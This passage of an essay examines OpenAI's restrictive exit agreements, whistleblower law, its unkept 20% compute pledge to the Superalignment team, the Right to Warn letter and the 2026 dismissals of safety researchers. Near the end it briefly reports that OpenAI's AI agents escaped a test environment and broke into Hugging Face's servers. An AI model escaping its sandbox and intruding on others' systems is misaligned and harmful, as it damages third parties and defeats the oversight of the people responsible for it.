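But OpenAI still runs the sales, and holders still depend on it. For years it offered few chances to donate equity to charity, and in 2024 it told staff that such rounds would probably be for current employees only. When it opened another donation window in November 2025, after a long delay, HR Grapevine (2025) noted that employees had been raising concerns about its control of their equity for years. A stock-market listing would do more to end that control than any promise, because former employees could then sell to anyone, usually after a waiting period.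 OpenAI filed draft paperwork for a listing in June 2026, but in August it was still deciding whether to go ahead.

### Whistleblowers and the law

Anonymous whistleblowers also complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about the exit agreements. In July 2024 the law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto said in *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) that OpenAI's contracts illegally blocked employees from taking safety concerns to federal regulators. The whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate the company's past agreements and review its efforts to fix them, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024).

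The leaked exit agreement is mixed evidence for this charge. It expressly allowed former employees to give information to any state or federal agency. But if an agency pursued a claim on their behalf, they gave up "any monetary or other recovery", which OpenAI might have read as covering the SEC's whistleblower rewards. Senator Chuck Grassley told the Associated Press that OpenAI's practices seemed to discourage whistleblowers from speaking up and from receiving "due compensation". The complaint also concerned the company's other employment contracts, so the exit agreement alone cannot show whether the charge is true.

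In a letter to Altman on 1 August, Grassley (2024) asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, and he requested copies of the new agreements. He also asked how often employees had sought the company's permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had given it.

Lessig pointed out that whistleblower law generally protects people who report illegal activity, while much of what worries AI safety researchers is legal. *Exodus* had argued that the scandal showed the need for the whistleblower protections in SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53. Under it, developers of the most advanced AI models cannot use contracts to stop certain safety staff from reporting a serious public danger to the authorities, even if the danger breaks no other law. At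 the federal level, Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in 2025, and Whistleblower Network News has run a petition urging Congress to pass it.

These measures would help an employee who wanted to warn a regulator, but would do little for one who wanted to criticise OpenAI in public. Federal labour law already protects some speech about working conditions, as the lawyer Matt Bruenig noted in *Fallout*, but it may not cover criticism of a company's products or its approach to AI risk.

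To address this gap, Mowshowitz thought lawmakers should consider banning non-disparagement clauses in future contracts, or at least limiting their breadth and duration. He also suggested that NDAs should not be allowed to require secrecy about their own existence, except in highly unusual circumstances. He did not want the government to cancel existing contracts, so a ban on non-disparagement clauses would have come too late for OpenAI's former staff.

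The proposal on secrecy is the more modest of the two, and it might have prevented more of the harm. If the first people to leave under the 2019 terms had been free to describe what they were asked to sign, their colleagues could have objected while still employed, and job candidates could have asked to have the clause removed before accepting equity.

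## What the post concluded about trusting OpenAI, and the record since

*Fallout* begins with employment contracts and ends by asking readers whether it makes sense to trust OpenAI "in any way". People outside an AI company can rarely check what it does about safety, so they rely on its promises and on the chance that somebody would complain if it broke them. Mowshowitz argued that companies act very differently when they believe they can bully everyone into keeping quiet. Such a company can make an impressive promise, drop it and expect nobody to find out.

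As a hypothetical example, suppose outsiders think a company is equally likely to keep or break a safety promise. If it broke the promise, there would be a 60% chance of a former employee saying so within a year. After a year without complaints, outsiders should be about 71% confident that the company had kept its word. If exit agreements cut the chance of exposure to 10%, outsiders should be only about 53% confident after a year without complaints.

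The silence then gives outsiders almost no reassurance, but it isn't evidence of a broken promise either. To show that OpenAI's promises were probably false, Mowshowitz needed examples of broken ones, or a reason to think its leaders were dishonest in general. The charge of general dishonesty is harder to support, because a company whose researchers take safety seriously can still have lawyers who write harsh exit papers. The argument also applies only to things that only insiders can see, and current staff could still talk to reporters anonymously.

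In a statement that Mowshowitz reprinted, Hilton wrote that AI companies reassure the public mainly through voluntary commitments, and that the public has no good way to tell whether they keep them. This version of the argument does not depend on anyone's character. He thought OpenAI's written framework for testing dangerous models was thorough, but wrote that staff who got too little time to apply it might have nobody to tell except the company.

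### The promise of 20% of compute

Mowshowitz's main example of a broken promise was about compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI models. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI had said it would devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years to the problem of controlling superintelligent AI.

OpenAI never gave its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised, according to Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told him that it received far less than 20%, and that OpenAI's leadership routinely refused its requests for extra chips. OpenAI did not respond to his questions. His sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity or both. Their fear of losing equity ties the promise to the exit agreements more closely than anything in Mowshowitz's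 own argument, although the story still came out within a year of the promise.

One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI had never explained how it would calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the fourth year. The table applies each version to a hypothetical company that had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023 and then doubled its total every year.

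| Year | Company's total | 20 units every year | 5 units every year | Most of it in year four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 (20%) | 5 (5%) | 1 (1%) |
| 2 | 200 | 20 (10%) | 5 (2.5%) | 1 (0.5%) |
| 3 | 400 | 20 (5%) | 5 (1.3%) | 1 (0.3%) |
| 4 | 800 | 20 (2.5%) | 5 (0.6%) | 17 (2.1%) |

Even on the most generous reading, the team's share falls from a fifth to a fortieth. Mowshowitz accepted that the promise was small compared with the growth OpenAI expected, but thought it was still substantial in practice. He called the idea that OpenAI could have left most of it until the fourth year "Obvious Nonsense".

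He was right as far as the team was concerned. Researchers cannot plan around chips that might arrive in three years, and OpenAI disbanded the team within a year. People had taken jobs because of the commitment, which Aschenbrenner, a former team member, said the company had used heavily in recruiting.

Whether OpenAI kept the literal promise is harder to judge. It pledged the compute to the problem rather than to one team, and said it expected "many teams to contribute". The four years do not end until July 2027. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon said in April 2026 that the company's alignment programme, which works on making AI do what people intend, was among its largest and most "compute rich". If OpenAI's total compute has grown anything like the invented company's, a fifth of what it had in 2023 is now a modest amount, and it may well have used that much on alignment since, though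 outsiders would need the company's figures to check.

Mowshowitz also called the promise a lie, reasoning that OpenAI either could have kept it or knew from the start that it couldn't. But the leadership may have meant it in July 2023 and changed its mind later. Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after the attempt to fire Altman, when the team lost Sutskever, the only member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. A change of mind would still be almost as strong a reason as a lie to doubt OpenAI's next promise.

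The post's other example, a dispute over the voice of the actress Scarlett Johansson, is weaker. Johansson said that Altman asked to use her voice in September 2023, that she refused, and that he asked again in May 2024, just before OpenAI demonstrated a ChatGPT voice that sounded strikingly like hers. OpenAI said the voice belonged to another actress. Mowshowitz accepted that the company probably had not told this actress to imitate Johansson, but he thought it had chosen her for the resemblance and found its denials implausible. The dispute may be evidence about OpenAI's frankness, but it has little to do with safety or with silencing staff.

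### The old board and the new one

Mowshowitz thought the board's dismissal of Altman might have lasted if former staff had been free to speak, but current staff forced his return, and they may have been under pressure themselves. Aschenbrenner said he was pressed to sign the staff letter calling for the board to resign, and refused. Mowshowitz concluded that the support of 95% of employees meant little if many had signed to protect themselves. Employees also had a tender offer coming up, and they would have lost the chance to sell their shares if the company had collapsed. These pressures help explain why the board lost, but also suggest that revelations from former employees would not have changed many minds.

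Two of the directors who had dismissed Altman, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, defended the decision in The Economist in May 2024. Mowshowitz thought they were still holding back, because they left out specific events that he was confident had influenced the board. He also objected that they had been two of the four directors who let Altman return, which he thought nobody who stood by the removal should have done. That objection seems too strict, because a director could believe that Altman deserved to go and still take him back when the alternative was a company with no staff.

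He then argued that it would be "highly reasonable" for the new board to fire Altman again, with better communications. The leaked documents and the compute report gave the directors grounds to question Altman, but a fair-minded board would have wanted his explanation first and would have faced the same risk of a staff revolt. The new board kept him, and he was still chief executive in autumn 2026.

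### Should anyone work at OpenAI?

Mowshowitz advised people not to join OpenAI, even to work on safety. Kokotajlo was a counterexample, since he had joined, seen how the company worked and then helped to expose it. Mowshowitz replied that Kokotajlo had made a difference because he was the first to refuse to sign, and that most people should assume they would be less brave. He thought they would go along with bad decisions to keep their influence and then never stop. He also thought OpenAI would use their safety research to improve its products and their presence to improve its reputation. He rejected the excuse that somebody worse would otherwise take the job.

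Mowshowitz warned people who didn't share his fears about AI that the equity would be an "albatross" around their necks. That warning looks wrong now, given how much the equity has risen in value and how much of it staff have sold. He was less firm with people who already worked at OpenAI, asking them to consider leaving but also to find out what the public might need to know and to demand changes.

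The best case for staying inside is that outsiders learned most of what they know about OpenAI from people who had worked there. Safety staff can also influence decisions before any harm is done. Amanda Askell said her colleagues at Anthropic included her in discussions about product launches, knowing she might delay a launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. After OpenAI dismissed them in 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that called the company's researchers "a frontline defense against things going wrong".

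Mowshowitz's warning probably applies less to people who can afford to leave. He wrote that anyone who can get a job at OpenAI can get plenty of others. An employee who remembers that and has savings outside the company should find it easier to refuse to sign a non-disparagement agreement, as Kokotajlo did.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, a week after *Fallout*, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter about warning the public. Eleven were from OpenAI, including Kokotajlo and Hilton, and the four who still worked there signed anonymously. The letter asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

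1. Do not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested economic benefits.
2. Set up an anonymous way for staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
3. Support a culture of open criticism in which staff can raise such concerns publicly, provided they protect trade secrets.
4. Do not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

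Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the letter "a serious error". He agreed that whistleblowers needed protection, but thought the fourth principle left safety staff free to publish secrets on their own judgement, which could itself be dangerous. He also feared it would damage trust. AI companies had let their staff talk freely about the risk of disaster as long as they kept confidential information private, and product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if they expected leaks.

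Achiam overstated what the letter asked for. Its signatories accepted that employees should first use an anonymous process, once an adequate one existed, and should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. But until a company had such a process, its staff would remain free to go straight to the public, and the letter did not specify who would decide whether a process was adequate. William Saunders, who had signed it, explained that the aim was to get companies to create a process people would use, and the threat of publicity was meant to give them a reason to do so.

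Mowshowitz thought the first three principles should be uncontroversial, though he doubted OpenAI would manage the third. He agreed with Achiam that the fourth went too far, but denied that it amounted to carte blanche. He thought no company could credibly promise not to retaliate, and he expected the threat of leaks to do a lot of damage. He preferred that employees break confidentiality only in extreme cases and accept the consequences, though he thought it reasonable to ask companies not to sue or blacklist them. OpenAI's spokeswoman answered the letter with a general statement that the company was proud of its safety record and welcomed debate.

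The letter revealed little. Platformer complained in *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* that the letter's signatories accused OpenAI of recklessness without offering many details. They could reply that confidentiality prevented them from saying more, but readers could not tell how much they were holding back. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who also signed, said he had nothing in particular to warn about and just wanted staff at every leading company to have the right to do so.

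### Altman's honesty since *Fallout*

A LessWrong reader of *Fallout* asked what had gone wrong with Mowshowitz's judgement of Altman. Two months earlier, Mowshowitz had written that he liked Altman, who "strives for what he believes is good". Another reader replied with the next passage, which named deception among Altman's greatest skills and warned that "you cannot trust what this man tells you". The first reader answered that even older posts had been warmer about Altman. Mowshowitz therefore already distrusted Altman by the time of the scandal, so he had less to retract than the question implied, but he was also unlikely to give Altman the benefit of the doubt.

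Mowshowitz's opinion had hardened by April 2026, when he wrote in *OpenAI #16* that Altman very obviously could not be trusted. He did not believe OpenAI would keep its contractual promise to respect the editorial independence of TBPN, a technology show it had bought. He also quoted roon, who had told another user that the alignment team did much the same work as the Superalignment team had, such as looking for deceptive behaviour in models. Mowshowitz accepted that this work was worth doing, but he doubted it would ever be enough for superintelligence, whichever team did it, and he thought OpenAI had no serious plan for controlling AI that advanced.

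He still found Altman's account of the falling-out with Musk more accurate than Musk's. That quarrel went before a jury in California the same spring, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The judge said the case came down to "who the jurors are going to believe", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026). Former colleagues, including Murati, gave evidence that Altman lacked candour, and he had to answer claims that he was a prolific liar, according to Ars Technica's *Altman forced to confront claims at OpenAI trial* (2026).

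The jury took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed the claims (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Because the three-year time limit decided the case, the court never ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, and the verdict neither confirms the testimony against Altman nor clears his name.

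### The dismissals of autumn 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate. Around the end of September OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

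OpenAI said an investigation had found that the safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that there was a pattern of misconduct, but did not give specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

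Korbak said that OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". Wang said that OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her the access for recruiting, and its IT department had failed to remove it when she asked. She said that she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it to the executive within minutes.

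Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced models monitorable. Korbak and colleagues wrote that Balesni had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. They also denied leaking concerns to The Information about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model, and said the resulting article had damaged their work. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

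Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024 had led to a similar disagreement. OpenAI said it fired him mainly for a leak, because he had shared a planning document with outside researchers. He said he had removed the confidential parts, and that the company told him he was being fired rather than warned because he had sent the board a memo on poor security. Mowshowitz had seen no denial from OpenAI, and thought the leak was a pretext if Aschenbrenner's account was true.

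On the public evidence, the 2026 dispute is about confidentiality. OpenAI has not accused the three of criticising it, and nobody has produced a document showing that it punished them for criticism. Even their own accounts are mostly about whether they handled information properly. But the dismissals could discourage criticism. Korbak and colleagues said that OpenAI was working out its rules for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along. If staff cannot tell which conversations with outside experts might get them fired, cautious employees will have fewer such conversations, whatever OpenAI intended.

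The law would probably not help them. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI said in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or raise concerns inside their company, but not those who go to private groups or the press. He thought this was probably right, and he withheld judgement on the dismissals until more was known. His distinction is hard to apply to Korbak's case, because OpenAI itself had brought in METR and the dispute is over how much Korbak was allowed to tell METR.

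Former employees could now criticise OpenAI more freely than in 2024. Within about a week of the first news reports, the three had published a four-page letter criticising the company and described their dismissals on social media. Under the old exit agreement, a former employee who did that would have risked their vested equity. In the letter, the three asked OpenAI for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety groups. Such rules would protect researchers who follow them, but would also make it easier for OpenAI to show that someone had broken them.
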